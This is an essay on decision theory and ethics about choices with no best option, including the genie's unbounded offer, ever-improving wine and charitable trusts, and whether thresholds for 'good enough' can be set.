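# Good-enough thresholds when no option is best

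## What does it mean for a choice to have no best option?

A no-best case is a choice in which every option is worse than some other available option. The standard example involves a genie who offers to give a person's life any finite degree of well-being the person names. No finite degree is the highest, so someone who asks for 1,000 units could have had 1,001. Tucker discusses the genie in *How to Think About Satisficing* and calls such choices "Ever Better Situations".

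An instruction to choose the best option cannot be followed in such a case. This is awkward for the theory of rational choice, much of which elaborates on that instruction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes expected utility theory as the prevailing account of instrumental rationality, meaning rationality in the pursuit of one's ends. Under that theory, a decision-maker multiplies the value of each possible outcome of an action by its probability, adds up the results, and takes the action with the highest total, but in the genie case there is no highest total.

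### Terms

An option is, roughly, a state of affairs that the chooser can bring about in the circumstances. Waiting can be an option. Tucker mentions a homeowner who has an offer on the house and could hold out for others; holding out is then ranked like any other option.

The "better than" ranking must be transitive, meaning that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Without that condition, a set of three options could lack a best one because A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The genie's ranking meets this condition, so the problem there comes from the supply of options.

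Maximizing is the rule that an option may be chosen only if no available option is better. Satisficing is the rule that an option may be chosen if it reaches a threshold that counts as good enough, even if a better one is available. The word "satisficing" comes from Herbert Simon, who thought that maximizing requires calculations no human being can carry out. Byron, in *Satisficing and Maximizing*, illustrates Simon's alternative with a bettor at the races who can keep the money, put $10 on a horse at 4 to 1, or put $10 on a long shot at 24 to 1. To maximize, the bettor needs a probability and a value for every result. To satisfice, the bettor only sorts results into satisfactory and unsatisfactory. Suppose that winning more than $100 is satisfactory, and so is losing $10 after a run for the money, while anything else is a disappointment. The long shot is then the only choice whose possible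 results are all satisfactory, and the bettor can identify it without multiplying probabilities by values.

Tucker uses "satisficing" more narrowly, for people who aim at a good-enough amount purely for its own sake. Tucker calls someone a "motivated submaximizer" if they want as much well-being as possible and ask the genie for a billion units only because there is no highest request. On the broader definition, the motive does not matter, and the billion-unit wish counts as satisficing if a billion is enough.

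In mathematics, the supremum of a set of values is the smallest number that none of them exceeds. If three options are worth 1, 2 and 3, the supremum of their values is 3, and one of the options reaches it. When values are numbers, a best option exists exactly when some option's value equals the supremum. There is no best option if the values have no upper bound, or if they have a supremum that no option reaches.

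### Three structures

Suppose, as in the genie's offer, that option *n* is worth *n*, so the values run 1, 2, 3 and so on without limit. Each option is worth one unit more than the one before it, and there is no limit to how much a person gives up by stopping. Someone who settles for a million, for example, could have had a billion.

If option *n* is worth 1 − 1/*n*, the values are 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, and so on, approaching 1 without reaching it. A guest who may take any share of a cake short of the whole cake faces a similar choice. The supremum is 1 because the values eventually exceed every lower number. For instance, every option from 1,001 onward is worth more than 0.999. There is still no best option, but someone who takes option 1,000 gives up less than one thousandth of a unit. For any margin ε > 0, however small, every option from 1/ε onward is within ε of the supremum. Such options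 are called near-optimal, or epsilon-optimal. The genie's offer contains no near-optimal wish because the value of the wishes has no upper bound.

The contrast between these two structures depends on the numbers measuring amounts of value. If they show only which option is better, then 1, 2, 3 and 0, 1/2, 2/3 describe the same ranking, and it is meaningless to call an option close to the ceiling. To say that a late option in the series is "nearly as good as it gets" is to assume that differences in value have sizes.

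Waiting cases have a further feature. Let stopping on day *n* be worth *n*, and let never stopping be worth 0. Each delay improves the result, yet delaying forever gives the worst result of all. The values of the stopping days may climb without limit or level off toward a ceiling; what marks a waiting case is the extra option at the end of the list, "never", whose value is nowhere near the values that lead up to it. (How somebody could arrive there through a series of individually sensible delays is a problem of its own.)

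### The wine, the devil and the trust

The philosopher John Pollock gave the simplest waiting case in 1983, in a passage that Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* reprints. A fine wine normally improves for a while and then goes bad, but EverBetter Wine "continues to get better forever". Any day is too early to drink it, since it will be better the next day, and an owner who keeps waiting never tastes it. Pollock's description leaves open whether the quality has a ceiling, which affects how much the owner gives up by drinking the wine. If its quality approaches a perfect score of 100, an owner who opens it at 99.9 has little to regret.

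Edward Gracely's 1988 version, which Futility Closet's *The Devil's Game* (2012) retells, has higher stakes. A woman in hell may play a game of chance once. If she wins she goes to heaven, and if she loses she stays in hell forever. Her chance of winning is 1/2 if she plays today, 2/3 if she plays tomorrow, 3/4 the day after, and so on. After a year it is about 0.997268, and one more day would add only about 0.000007. But heaven offers infinite joy and another day of torment is finite, so even that tiny increase seems worth the wait. The same reasoning applies every day after. Gracely points out that waiting forever defeats the purpose, since she would be staying in hell to improve her odds of leaving it.

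There is no best option here because the prize is infinite. If winning were only a million times as good as a day of torment is bad, the gain from waiting another day would drop below the harm after about a thousand days, and she should play then. The infinite prize also creates a problem that the story doesn't address. Half of an infinite value is infinite, and so is 99 percent of it, so multiplying probability by value gives the same total for every day she might play, which makes the days equally good. For each day to be better than the last, we need the extra premise that a higher chance of heaven is better than a lower one even when the products are equal. Most people would accept that premise.

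Unlike the wine and the devil's offer, the charitable trust requires neither an immortal owner nor a devil. Money in a trust earns compound interest and human need persists, so whatever closing date the founder picks, a later one would have helped more people. *When to Terminate a Charitable Trust?* (Landesman, 1995) describes altruistic maximizers who face "an infinite series of ever-better options, but no best choice". *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) groups this case with the wine and the devil's offer and calls it the realistic variant.

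In *When Does Charity Do the Most Good?*, Buchanan (2016) describes a foundation with $100 million. For $100, a price that stays constant in real terms, it can free one patient from the symptoms of an incurable disease for a year. The fund earns 3 percent a year after inflation, so it could treat 1,000,000 people today or 1,030,000 next year. In a little under fifty years it reaches $400 million, enough to treat 4 million people, and fifty years later it could treat 16 million. Buchanan holds that when people live makes no difference to how much their suffering matters, so treating 4 million people later counts for four times as much as treating 1 million now. The foundation has the same reason to wait at every date, and each year it waits, that year's patients go untreated.

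Buchanan presented the puzzle at a conference on philanthropy and invited the audience to attack its assumptions. One participant, who ran a foundation, said she would spend some of the money checking whether the disease really was incurable, and that spending now might lower the price of treatment. In both suggestions, early spending is an investment, and if it returns more than 3 percent a year, the argument for waiting fails.

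80,000 Hours' *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ might allow you to do far more good*, an interview about giving later, raises the risk that war, revolution or financial collapse destroys a fund meant to last for centuries. Suppose that risk is 1 percent a year. Buchanan's fund then has only about a 37 percent chance of surviving a century, but if it survives it will have grown nineteenfold, so the expected number of people treated is about 7 million, against 1 million today. The expected number keeps rising by nearly 2 percent a year, so there is still no best date. Spending everything at once would be best only if the yearly risk were above about 2.9 percent. The same calculation applies to anyone who, unlike Buchanan, counts next year's benefits for slightly less than this year's. There is still no best date if the discount is 2 percent a year, but at 3 percent it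 is best to spend everything at once.

### When a best option must exist

A finite set of ranked options always has a best one, possibly tied with others. You can find one by going through the options one at a time and keeping the better of the current favourite and the new option. *Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices* (2022) relies on this fact in one of its proofs, taking it from a theorem in Birkhoff's 1940 work that every finite, non-empty set has a maximal member, meaning one that no other member beats.

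With infinitely many options, a best option may or may not exist. A standard theorem of mathematical analysis guarantees that one exists if the set of options is nonempty and compact and value is upper semicontinuous.

When there is a notion of distance between options, a set of options is compact if every infinite sequence of them has a subsequence that closes in on an option in the set. The numbers from 0 to 1, including both ends, are compact. Without 1 they are not, because 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on close in on 1, which is no longer in the set. The whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on are not compact either, because they keep growing without closing in on any number.

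Upper semicontinuity rules out a sudden drop in value at the limit but allows a sudden rise. If a sequence of options converges to a limiting option, that option must be worth at least as much as the level their values approach.

Compactness and upper semicontinuity together guarantee a best option. The proof starts with a sequence of options whose values approach the supremum. By compactness, a subsequence converges to an option in the set. By upper semicontinuity, that option is worth at least the supremum, and since no option can be worth more, it is best. The two conditions are not necessary. Options worth 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on include a best one, worth 1, even though their values approach 0 and no option is worth 0.

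The genie's offer and the almost-whole cake both fail compactness. Letting the guest take the whole cake fixes the problem by adding the missing option. A similar fix doesn't work for the wine. If "never" is added to the list of drinking days, and later and later days are treated as approaching it, the set of options becomes compact. But value drops sharply at "never", so upper semicontinuity fails and there is still no best day.

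### Ties, incomparable options and ignorance

Maximizing works well enough in several situations that could be described as having no best option, such as a tie. If two glasses of wine are identical, neither is *the* best, but neither is worse than the other, so a maximizer may take either. In the genie's offer, by contrast, there is no option a maximizer may take.

Incomparable options are harder to tell apart from no-best cases. In Tucker's example, one option is best for one good and very good for another, a second option has the reverse strengths, and there is no common measure for trading off the two goods. Neither option is better overall, nor are they equal. *Higher-Order Decision Theory* (2015) discusses the economist Amartya Sen's point that people often have to decide before they have ranked every option, so no choice is optimal in the classical sense. An option can still be maximal,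 which the paper explains as "not known to be worse than any attainable outcome". Both of Tucker's options are maximal, but no wish to the genie is, because each is known to be worse than some other wish. The Stanford Encyclopedia likewise lists unbounded value and incommensurable goods as separate challenges to expected utility theory.

Ignorance can also lead someone to settle for a good-enough option, even when a best one exists. A diner choosing a wine may stop at the first satisfactory bottle because searching the whole cellar would take all evening, though the cellar may well contain a best bottle. Byron describes satisficing in this role as a "stopping rule", a principled way to end a search when the alternatives are not all in view. To set such cases aside, Tucker defines a situation as transparent if the chooser knows what all the options are and how they rank. The genie's offer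 can be fully transparent, in which case no further information would help the person choose. Arguments for satisficing that rest on the effort of searching or thinking therefore do not apply to transparent cases with no best option.

### Are real options ever infinite?

A natural objection is that no-best cases are puzzles about fictions, because real option sets are always finite and a finite ranked set always has a best member. For example, people die, bank balances come in cents, and someone talking to a genie can say only so many digits.

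Arntzenius and colleagues consider banning infinite option sets from decision theory, but treat the ban as a last resort because it looks ad hoc. They have a point about theory, since a rule of choice that works only because the universe happens to be small enough has not been shown to be correct. This does not show, however, that anyone has ever faced a choice with no best option.

In *Against Optimality*, a paper on planning by autonomous machines, Pollock argues that outside carefully limited "toy problems" there is usually no best plan, because a plan can always be extended with another useful step. He imagines an office robot that must copy a document and deliver it to one of two offices. Delivering to office 1 takes fewer resources, so it looks like the better plan. But delivering to office 2 and then recharging the battery is better still, and delivering to office 1 and then recharging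 is better than that. The argument depends on comparing plans of different lengths. If every candidate plan must cover the rest of the robot's existence, none can be extended, and a best one may exist. Pollock replies that no agent could find it, since a machine that distinguishes just 300 yes-or-no features of the world would have to plan for 2^300 situations, about 10^90, which is more than the estimated number of elementary particles in the universe. That is a good reason for robots not to look for the best plan, but it retreats from the claim that there is none, because a robot that can't find the best plan is only ignorant of which plan is best.

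A long finite series of options still behaves somewhat like an infinite one. *The philanthropist’s paradox*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that if the universe eventually ends, the trust does have a best closing date, shortly before there is nobody left to help. Until then, waiting beats spending, just as in the endless version. The best date depends entirely on when the end comes, so if the end comes a century later, the best date does too. Settling for 90 percent of the best result barely widens the choice of dates. With growth at 3 percent a year, the money can go out only on the best date or in the three years before it.

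The finite series also differs from the endless one because it has a best option, which a maximizer can choose. A trustee who takes the better option at every step arrives at the best date instead of at "never". Similarly, a genie who caps wishes at a trillion units poses no puzzle, because the person can ask for a trillion. If it still seems monstrous to leave patients untreated until the last possible year, the objection is to counting only the total number of people helped, and it would be just as fair with only two dates to choose from.

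It is also not enough for the objection that every series ends somewhere. The fund with a 1 percent chance of destruction each year is certain to perish eventually, but it could still exist at any given date, however late. The expected number of people treated rises with every year the founder adds to the closing date, so a founder who chooses that date by expected value has no best option, even though the fund cannot last forever. This would not happen if there were a known last date, or if the danger eventually grew faster than the money.

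## If every option is worse than another, is every choice wrong?

A founder who has to pick a closing date for a trust, when some later date would always do more good, seems bound to choose wrongly. The reasoning is short:

1. An option is permissible only if no available option is better.
2. In a no-best case, every option is worse than some other available option.
3. So in a no-best case, no option is permissible.

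The first line is the rule of maximizing and the second is the definition of a no-best case, so anyone who accepts both has to accept the third. This conclusion conflicts with most people's unstated belief that there is always at least one thing a person may do. Refusing to choose doesn't avoid the problem, because refusing is also an option, and usually one of the worst. The argument has the same form whether "permissible" means morally permissible or merely rational.

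Philosophers disagree about which claim to give up. Roy Sorensen accepts the conclusion and gives up the belief that some option is always permissible. Pollock and David Schmidtz, in *Rationality within Reason* (1992), keep that belief and reject maximizing, at least for cases like these. People who think that real choices always have finitely many options deny that no-best cases arise. Defenders of a scalar ethics, in which acts are only better or worse than one another, drop permissibility.

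The smallest change to the argument that blocks its conclusion is to require maximizing only when there is a best option. Akshath Jitendranath, for instance, limits the duty to optimize in this way. But this leaves the chooser without guidance when no option is best, which is a serious gap if some options are terrible. Daniel Muñoz, in *Infinite Options, Intransitive Value, and Supererogation*, illustrates this with the Deontic Dial, a case he credits to Blake Barley. Someone can set the dial to any number from 0 to 1. Either extreme brings disaster, and between them a higher number is always better. No setting is best, so the limited duty doesn't rule out even the two disastrous settings.

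### Accepting that every choice is irrational

Sorensen defends the conclusion in *Originless Sin* (2006). According to Tucker, Sorensen holds that the lack of a best option guarantees that the choice is irrational. Philosophers call such a situation a rational dilemma. The chooser need not have done anything wrong beforehand, unlike someone who makes two promises knowing that they can keep only one.

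The case for this view is the case for maximizing. Schmidtz makes part of it well, although he doesn't share Sorensen's conclusion. Suppose you are selling a house and receive two offers at once, $200,000 and $210,000. Both are satisfactory and you prefer the larger. You can't justify taking the smaller by calling it satisfactory, since the larger is satisfactory too. Likewise, someone who asks the genie for 1,000 units of well-being can't justify the request by saying that 1,000 is plenty, since 1,001 is also plenty and the lower request has nothing else in its favour.

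One objection to this view is that it makes a person who has always chosen rationally irrational the moment a genie makes a generous offer, whatever they do next. The view also gives little guidance, because it counts both a wish for one unit and a wish for a billion as irrational. Someone who accepts the dilemma can add that irrationality comes in degrees and that the one-unit wish is far more irrational. But then only the difference in degree helps the person choose.

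Readers disagree about Michael Slote's position. Tucker lists a passage of Slote's *Beyond Optimizing* (1989) among the works on the permissive side, but others take the same chapter to defend rational dilemmas. The two readings are compatible if the dilemma arises only for people who want as much as they can get. Someone with modest wants could then rationally name a modest sum, while a person with unlimited wants would be irrational whatever sum they named.

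*Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue*, an earlier lecture by Slote (1985), discusses fairy tales in which the hero has a single wish and asks for a pot of gold, or for enough money to keep the family comfortable for life. The hero could have asked for more and may admit that more would have made him better off. Readers don't usually find him irrational, and the tales don't portray him as foolish, though fairy tales readily mock human folly. Philip Pettit objected that a person with such modest wants has a reason to choose moderate wealth but no reason to choose it *over* great wealth. Slote replies that the person does have a reason, which is that great wealth is much more than they need, even if a maximizer wouldn't find this persuasive.

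Slote limits the claim in a footnote. A moderate seller with firm offers of $80,000 and $90,000 for the same house may well take the higher, because the extra $10,000 might come in useful, whereas the fairy-tale hero is certain never to need more than he asked for. The hero's case relies heavily on that certainty. It is easier to have enough gold than enough well-being, since more well-being is by definition a benefit. The idea is harder still to apply to the charitable trust, where the founder is content but the patients need more. Slote thinks ordinary morality sometimes lets people do less good for others than they could do with no extra sacrifice, but the founder still cannot say "much more than I need" on the patients' behalf.

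### Picking a day without a reason for that day

Tucker cites Pollock, Schmidtz, Slote and Bruce Langtry for the view that someone facing the genie can rationally choose some arbitrarily high degree of well-being. Schmidtz uses the wine to explain how such a choice could be rational. An immortal owner might decide to drink it by the end of the year and then pick New Year's Eve, the best date within that limit. The owner can't defend choosing New Year's Eve over New Year's Day, when the wine will be better, but can defend picking some day over never picking one. Schmidtz thinks the choice is rational in this sense.

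He calls this "picking", a word Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser had used for choices between options when a person is indifferent between them. The owner of the wine isn't indifferent between any two days but still has to pick.

Schmidtz's solution is hard to reconcile with a condition he sets earlier in the same paper, that a choice is rational only if the chooser did not recognize clearly better reasons for choosing one of the alternatives. On New Year's Eve the owner recognizes a clearly better reason for waiting until the next day. Schmidtz avoids this problem by having the owner compare two broad options, "pick a day" and "never pick a day", and the first is plainly better. But if the owner compares "a day this century", "a day in some later century" and "never", picking a day this century is no longer best, and the owner could go on to divide the later centuries in the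 same way. The fact that Schmidtz's grouping has a best option doesn't show that it is the right grouping to use.

His argument does show that never drinking the wine is irrational, while the restricted duty to optimize could not establish a comparable result for the dial. But it doesn't distinguish among the days, because drinking the wine tonight, before it has improved at all, is also better than never drinking it. The phrase "arbitrarily high" suggests that wishing for one unit would not be enough, but the need to pick something cannot explain why.

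*Consequences of the Non-Existence of Perfect Theoretical Rationality*, a post on an internet forum, raises a related objection. If the only options were 999 units and a million units, taking 999 would be irrational. But if the options included every finite number of units, a person who took 999 would count as rational, so adding better options would make an irrational choice rational.

This conflicts with a standard requirement on choice, the Chernoff condition, under which an acceptable option stays acceptable when other options are removed. Suppose a billion is an acceptable wish when every finite wish is available. By the Chernoff condition, it is still acceptable when the only other option is a billion and one, but a maximizer must then choose the larger number. The same conflict arises for any larger wish, so anyone who maximizes between two options and accepts some wish when every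 finite wish is available has to reject the condition.

A defender of the permissive view can reply that the two situations differ. Someone who picks the worse of two options could have chosen in a way that left nothing to regret, but nobody facing the genie could. *Can God Satisfice?* (Kraay 2013) describes a similar reply that theists make about a creator who has no best world to create. The reply is a good reason to tolerate some shortfall, but it doesn't show how much, because it applies equally to choosing 999 and choosing a billion.

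### An "ought" that needs no best option

A version of this problem arises in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. The usual rule is that a person ought to do A if all the best options are ways of doing A. When there are no best options, "all the best options are ways of doing A" is true whatever A is, just as it is true that all the children of a childless man are doctors. Parent (2021), in *Preference Semantics for Hansson-type Dyadic Deontic Logic*, infers that everything becomes obligatory. Under the usual rule, then, someone facing the genie ought to ask for exactly three units and also ought not to.

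To avoid this result, the usual rule needs what logicians call the limit assumption, roughly that the possibilities under consideration always include a best one. David Lewis rejected that assumption in 1973 and favoured a different rule, which Parent also credits to Sven Danielsson (1968) and Bas van Fraassen (1972). Put in terms of options, it is this:

> A person ought to do A if some available way of doing A is better than every available option that is not a way of doing A.

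In *Preference Semantics for Deontic Logic Part I*, Goble (2003) calls the option that satisfies the rule a threshold, because every option at least as good as it is also a way of doing A. The two rules agree when any two options can be compared and there is a best one. They differ only when the options improve forever.

Under Lewis's rule, a person facing the genie ought to ask for more than 1,000 units, because one way of doing so, asking for 1,001, is better than every request for 1,000 or fewer. The same is true for every number *n*, since a request for *n* + 1 is better than every request for *n* or fewer. The rule also gives sensible results for the dial. Someone ought to set it above 0.9 and below 1, because 0.95 is better than 1 and better than anything from 0 to 0.9. For the same reason, they ought to set it above 0.99, above 0.999 and so on, but always below 1.

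Linguists use a similar definition of "must". *The Limit Assumption* (Kaufmann 2017) discusses Angelika Kratzer's version, adapted from Lewis, in which a claim is necessary if from any option one can reach an option where the claim is true and remains true at every better option. In the genie case, this makes it necessary to ask for more than 1,000 units, because a person who starts at 3 can move to a request above 1,000, and every better request is also above 1,000. Kratzer admitted that the definition was complicated, but adopted it because nobody can assume that there is a best option. Other linguists assume that there is one so that they can use a simpler definition.

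Lewis's rule still leads to the conclusion that Sorensen accepts, because it makes no specific wish permissible. Suppose a person asks for exactly 1,000 units. Asking for 1,001 is a way of not asking for exactly 1,000, and it is better, so the person ought not to ask for exactly 1,000. The same is true of every other number, and in deontic logic an act is permissible only if there is no duty to avoid it.

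It also implies that the less specific act of asking for an even number is permissible, although asking for any particular even number is wrong. There is no duty to avoid asking for an even number, because no odd request is better than every even one. This is strange because normally, if you may do something, there is some way you may do it.

### Does "ought" still imply "can"?

The person facing the genie now has infinitely many duties. Anyone can meet a finite number of them together. For example, asking for a million and one meets the duties to ask for more than ten, more than a thousand and more than a million. But nobody can meet all of them, because no finite number is larger than every finite number. Someone who asks for a million fulfils about a million of these duties and breaks infinitely many others.

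Many philosophers believe that "ought" implies "can", a principle also known as Kant's Law. Paul McNamara lists the limit assumption alongside this principle and Sartre's dilemma among the puzzles about conflicting obligations in his survey of deontic logic. Whether a case with no best option violates the principle depends on whether the principle applies to each duty separately or to all of them together.

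Each duty can be fulfilled on its own, since for any *n*, a person can ask for more than *n*. Only a single duty to exceed every finite number, combining them all, would be impossible to fulfill. Lewis's rule creates no such duty, because no available option would fulfill it. Standard deontic logic does have an aggregation principle, under which a duty to do A and a duty to do B yield a duty to do both. Repeated use of this principle can combine any finite number of duties, but not the whole infinite list.

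This makes the no-best case logically milder than an ordinary conflict of duties. Suppose somebody has a duty to do A and a duty not to do A. Aggregation combines these into a duty to do both, which is impossible. Goble points out that if a duty also brings with it a duty to do whatever follows logically from it, then every act becomes a duty, so a logic that allows such conflicts has to abandon aggregation. A logic that allows endless improvement can keep it. Goble proves that standard deontic logic has exactly the same theorems whether or not the ranking is allowed to improve without end. Each of its formulas is finite, so none of them can express the conflict among infinitely many duties.

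Someone who accepts the dilemma can therefore keep the principle that a person can fulfil each duty individually, but must give up the stronger principle that a person can always fulfil all of their duties together. I would not call that a small loss if the reason for believing that "ought" implies "can" is that it is unfair to blame people for what they could not avoid. The founder of the trust could not avoid closing it too early by some measure. It would be fair to blame the founder for closing it after one year rather than ten, but not merely because a later date was available, since that would have been true of any date.

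### Better than duty requires

Ordinary morality already makes exceptions to maximizing. Giving a spare kidney to a stranger is better than keeping it, but most people think keeping it is permissible. Philosophers call acts like the donation supererogatory, or beyond the call of duty. Tucker mentions two further exceptions: people may favour their own families, and they may refuse to violate somebody's rights even when doing so would produce a better result.

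None of these exceptions applies to the genie case. A person may keep a kidney because giving it up is a sacrifice, but asking for a larger number requires no sacrifice. Muñoz cites a moral version of the case from Christoph Fehige, in which John can name any number and save that many people from starvation. John would give up nothing, take nothing from his family and violate nobody's rights by naming a larger number. If he may stop at a million, it must be because there is no best option.

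Having infinitely many options also creates a problem for the idea of supererogation, because there may be no *worst* permissible option. Muñoz's example is the Tradeoff Dial, which a person can set to any number above 0, up to and including 1. A setting of *x* gives that person *x* days of serious pain and spares a stranger, Ingrid, 2*x* days of even worse pain. The best setting is 1, but every setting is permissible because people have a right not to suffer for strangers. Muñoz argues that every setting is also supererogatory, since each does more for Ingrid than infinitely many lower, permissible settings.

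On one common definition, an act is supererogatory if it is permissible and incompatible with the moral minimum, the least good that a person may do. The Tradeoff Dial has no such minimum, so no setting goes beyond duty under this definition. Another definition requires the act to be permissible and better than some permissible alternative. This gives the answer Muñoz wants for the dial, but he thinks it fails if options can form a cycle. Suppose charity A is better than B, B is better than C, and so on down to Z, which is better than A. Every donation would then be supererogatory, although a donor who kept switching to a better charity would end up back at the start. He tentatively adds that the supererogatory act must also compare at least as well with every other option as the permissible alternative does.

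Holly Smith (2023), in *Can a single account of supererogation handle both finite and infinite cases?*, accepts Muñoz's verdict on the dial but wants a definition of supererogation that also fits comparisons between people. For example, a soldier who dies saving a comrade does something more supererogatory than one who loses an arm doing so. For ordinary cases, Smith measures how far an act goes beyond duty by adding the agent's sacrifice to the act's moral value, each measured from the lowest permissible level. The Tradeoff Dial has no lowest permissible level, so this method can't be used there. Muñoz's definition avoids that problem but, Smith argues, cannot handle the comparisons between people. She concludes that finite and infinite choices may need separate definitions.

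A possible repair for this particular dial is to count from zero pain and zero relief, the limit that the lower settings approach. A setting of 0.5 would then count as causing half a day of pain and sparing Ingrid a full day. The repair works because the settings have a lower limit, even though none of them reaches it. If the permissible options kept getting worse without bound, there would be no such point to count from.

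### Better and worse without right and wrong

All of these difficulties come from trying to divide options into permissible and impermissible ones. Scalar consequentialists, of whom Alastair Norcross is the best known, reject this division. They think an act is better than some alternatives and worse than others, by larger or smaller amounts, but is neither permissible nor impermissible. If they are right, the argument at the start of this section fails at its first line, which gives a condition for permissibility.

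The scalar view fits the genie's offer well. On this view, asking for 1,000 units is better than asking for 500 and worse than asking for 2,000, but it is not wrong. The view also avoids the conflict with the Chernoff condition, because it does not classify options as acceptable or unacceptable.

Scalar consequentialism can say which of any two options is better, but this doesn't fully guide a choice from the whole list. A scalar consequentialist can tell the owner of the wine that opening it on any day is better than never opening it, and can tell the person at the dial to stay away from both ends. If the dial's value rises in step with its number toward a ceiling of 1, anyone who has reached 0.999 has almost nothing left to gain. But when asked which wish to make, a scalar consequentialist can say only that a larger one would be better. In an ordinary choice, they could at least point to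 the best option.

The scalar view is more informative after the choice than before it. Suppose one person asked the genie for one unit and another asked for a billion. A scalar consequentialist can say that the second did better by 999,999,999 units without deciding whether either wish was good enough. But because the offer had no limit, there is no limit to how much better either person could have done.

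## Why do thresholds defined by the best option fail?

Anyone who thinks that wishing for a billion units is acceptable and wishing for one unit is not has to set a threshold between them. In everyday choices, "good enough" often means close to the best available option, so it is natural to start by defining the threshold that way.

In *Satisficing and Substantive Values*, Hurka (2014) separates two meanings of "good enough", a distinction he had drawn in a 1990 article. In absolute-level satisficing, an outcome is good enough if it is above a fixed level of goodness. In comparative satisficing, an outcome is good enough if it is reasonably close to the best one the person could bring about.

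Suppose the absolute rule sets a fixed level of 100, and the comparative rule requires 80 percent of the largest possible improvement. An aid worker who can raise a village's well-being from 40 to at most 110 may stop at 100 under the absolute rule and at 96 under the comparative rule. If the village is at 10 and cannot get past 50, the absolute rule requires raising it to 50, just as maximizing would, while the comparative rule requires only 42. If the village is already at 120 and could reach 200, the absolute rule requires no improvement, while the comparative rule requires raising it to 184.

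Comparative thresholds have some appeal. According to *Order-k Rationality* (Barberà, de Clippel and colleagues, 2019), it is natural in many settings for the threshold to vary with the options. A job seeker may accept a wage in a downturn that they would otherwise refuse, and a shopper whose income rises may no longer be satisfied with the same purchases.

Critics usually object that comparative satisficing permits too much. Hurka argues that it would let someone relieve only part of a person's intense pain when relieving all of it would require no sacrifice. In *Satisficers Still Get Away with Murder!*, Slater retells Tim Mulgan's case of a trolley carrying ten people toward a cliff. A bystander can stop it by pushing a heavy sandbag or by shooting Bob, who will fall onto the tracks. Shooting Bob saves ten people and kills one, which is roughly 90 percent of the good the bystander could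 do, so a rule that requires 90 percent permits it.

When no option is best, comparative rules tend to permit nothing. To guide the choice, a rule must permit at least one option and exclude at least one. A rule that permits no option leaves the chooser in Sorensen's dilemma, and a rule that excludes no option gives no guidance. Meeting this requirement doesn't make a rule sensible, since a rule that permitted only even-numbered wishes would meet it.

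### A fraction of the best, or a distance from it

Vallentyne (2006), in *Against Maximizing Act-Consequentialism*, lists several ways to set a satisfactory level, beginning with a percentage of the greatest available value. If the percentage is 90 and the options are worth 1, 2, 3 and so on, there is no greatest value, and the result depends on how the rule happens to be worded. If an option is permissible only when it is worth at least 90 percent of the best, nothing is permissible, because there is no best option to compare it with. If an option is wrong only when it is worth less than 90 percent of the best, nothing is wrong, for the same reason.

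We can avoid this by leaving out the word "best" and calling an option permissible if it is worth at least 90 percent of *every* available option. When the values are positive and there is a best option, this gives the same answer as before. In the genie's offer it permits nothing, because someone who asks for *n* units could have asked for 2*n*, and *n* is only half of that. Lowering the percentage doesn't help, because even at 1 percent, any wish for more than 100*n* rules out a wish for *n*.

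A maximum distance fails in the same way. If a wish has to come within 100 units of every other wish, *n* fails because one could wish for *n* + 101. If the allowance is a billion units, *n* fails because one could wish for *n* plus a billion and one.

Both rules work when option *n* is worth 1 − 1/*n*, because the supremum, 1, can replace the missing best option. The 90 percent rule permits option 10, worth exactly 0.9, and every later option. It excludes option 9, worth 8/9, because 8/9 is less than 90 percent of the value of option 82 or any later option. The rule of coming within 0.01 of the supremum permits option 100 and every later option.

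This distance rule is near-optimality with ε = 0.01. Whenever the values have a finite supremum, some option is near-optimal for any ε > 0. If every option fell more than ε short of the supremum, then the supremum minus ε would also be an upper bound on the values, so the supremum would not be the lowest upper bound.

Distance is more dependable here than a fraction, because a fraction makes sense only if the scale has a meaningful zero. If we add 9 to every value in the last example, the options are worth 9, 9.5, 9.67 and so on, approaching 10. The differences between them don't change, but even the worst option is now worth 90 percent of the supremum, so the 90 percent rule excludes nothing. If the options are instead losses worth −1, −1/2, −1/3 and so on, the supremum is 0, and so is 90 percent of it. No option reaches 0, so the rule permits nothing. In both cases the distance rule still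 permits exactly the options from the 100th onward.

The percentage in the trolley case also depends on where we start counting. Shooting Bob achieves 90 percent of the best result if we count lives gained over doing nothing (nine out of a possible ten), but about 91 percent if we count survivors (ten out of eleven). Hurka's comparative rule removes this ambiguity by measuring improvements from the present situation. A threshold based on distance from the best option doesn't need a zero point, but it does need a unit, because a shortfall of 0.01 could be trivial or terrible depending on what one unit amounts to.

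In *Infinity in ethics*, Vallentyne (2001) writes that when there are infinitely many options and none is maximally valuable, morality can demand at most that we "almost maximize" or, more weakly, that we do enough. The guest with the cake can almost maximize, but the person facing the genie can't, so only the weaker demand applies. We can't define "enough" for that person as a fraction of the best or a distance from it.

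Some thresholds depend on a best option implicitly. *Against Maximizing Act-Consequentialism* mentions a level set by maximizing a function that gives extra weight to the agent's own well-being. In Fehige's starvation case, naming a larger number does not make John worse off, so the weighted total also keeps rising with the number and has no maximum to set the level.

Slater discusses effort-satisficing, which requires people to do at least as much good as they could with a certain amount of effort. If all numbers are equally easy to say, there is no maximum amount of good that John could do with any given effort, so the rule sets no threshold. The rule does set one if longer numbers take more effort. If John need only make the effort of saying ten digits, the threshold is 9,999,999,999.

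The article *When Enough Is Not Enough Satisficing and Moral Efficiency* proposes that the ratio of utility to burden should be high enough. Suppose that making any wish imposes one unit of burden on the person, and that a ratio of 1,000 is high enough. Every wish for at least 1,000 units of utility then passes. But this works only because somebody set the figure of 1,000 without looking at the other wishes. If wishing imposes no burden, the ratio is undefined because its denominator is zero.

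### Rank among the options

A threshold can also depend on an option's place in the ranking. Barberà and colleagues study people who always choose from their top *k* options, where *k* might be a fixed number or a fifth of the total. Vallentyne suggests a similar threshold, which an option meets if it is at least as valuable as 80 percent of the alternatives. These rules use only the order of the options, so they don't need a scale of value with a zero or a unit.

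Barberà and colleagues assume a finite set of alternatives, and the rule can fail when there are infinitely many. In the series 1, 2, 3 and so on, option *n* has *n* − 1 options below it and infinitely many above it. An option in the top ten has at most nine above it, so no option in this series is in the top ten, or even the top million.

Thresholds defined by percentages also fail. Option 1,000 is at least as good as 80 percent of the first 1,250 options, but only 0.1 percent of the first million. For every option, this percentage approaches zero as the list gets longer.

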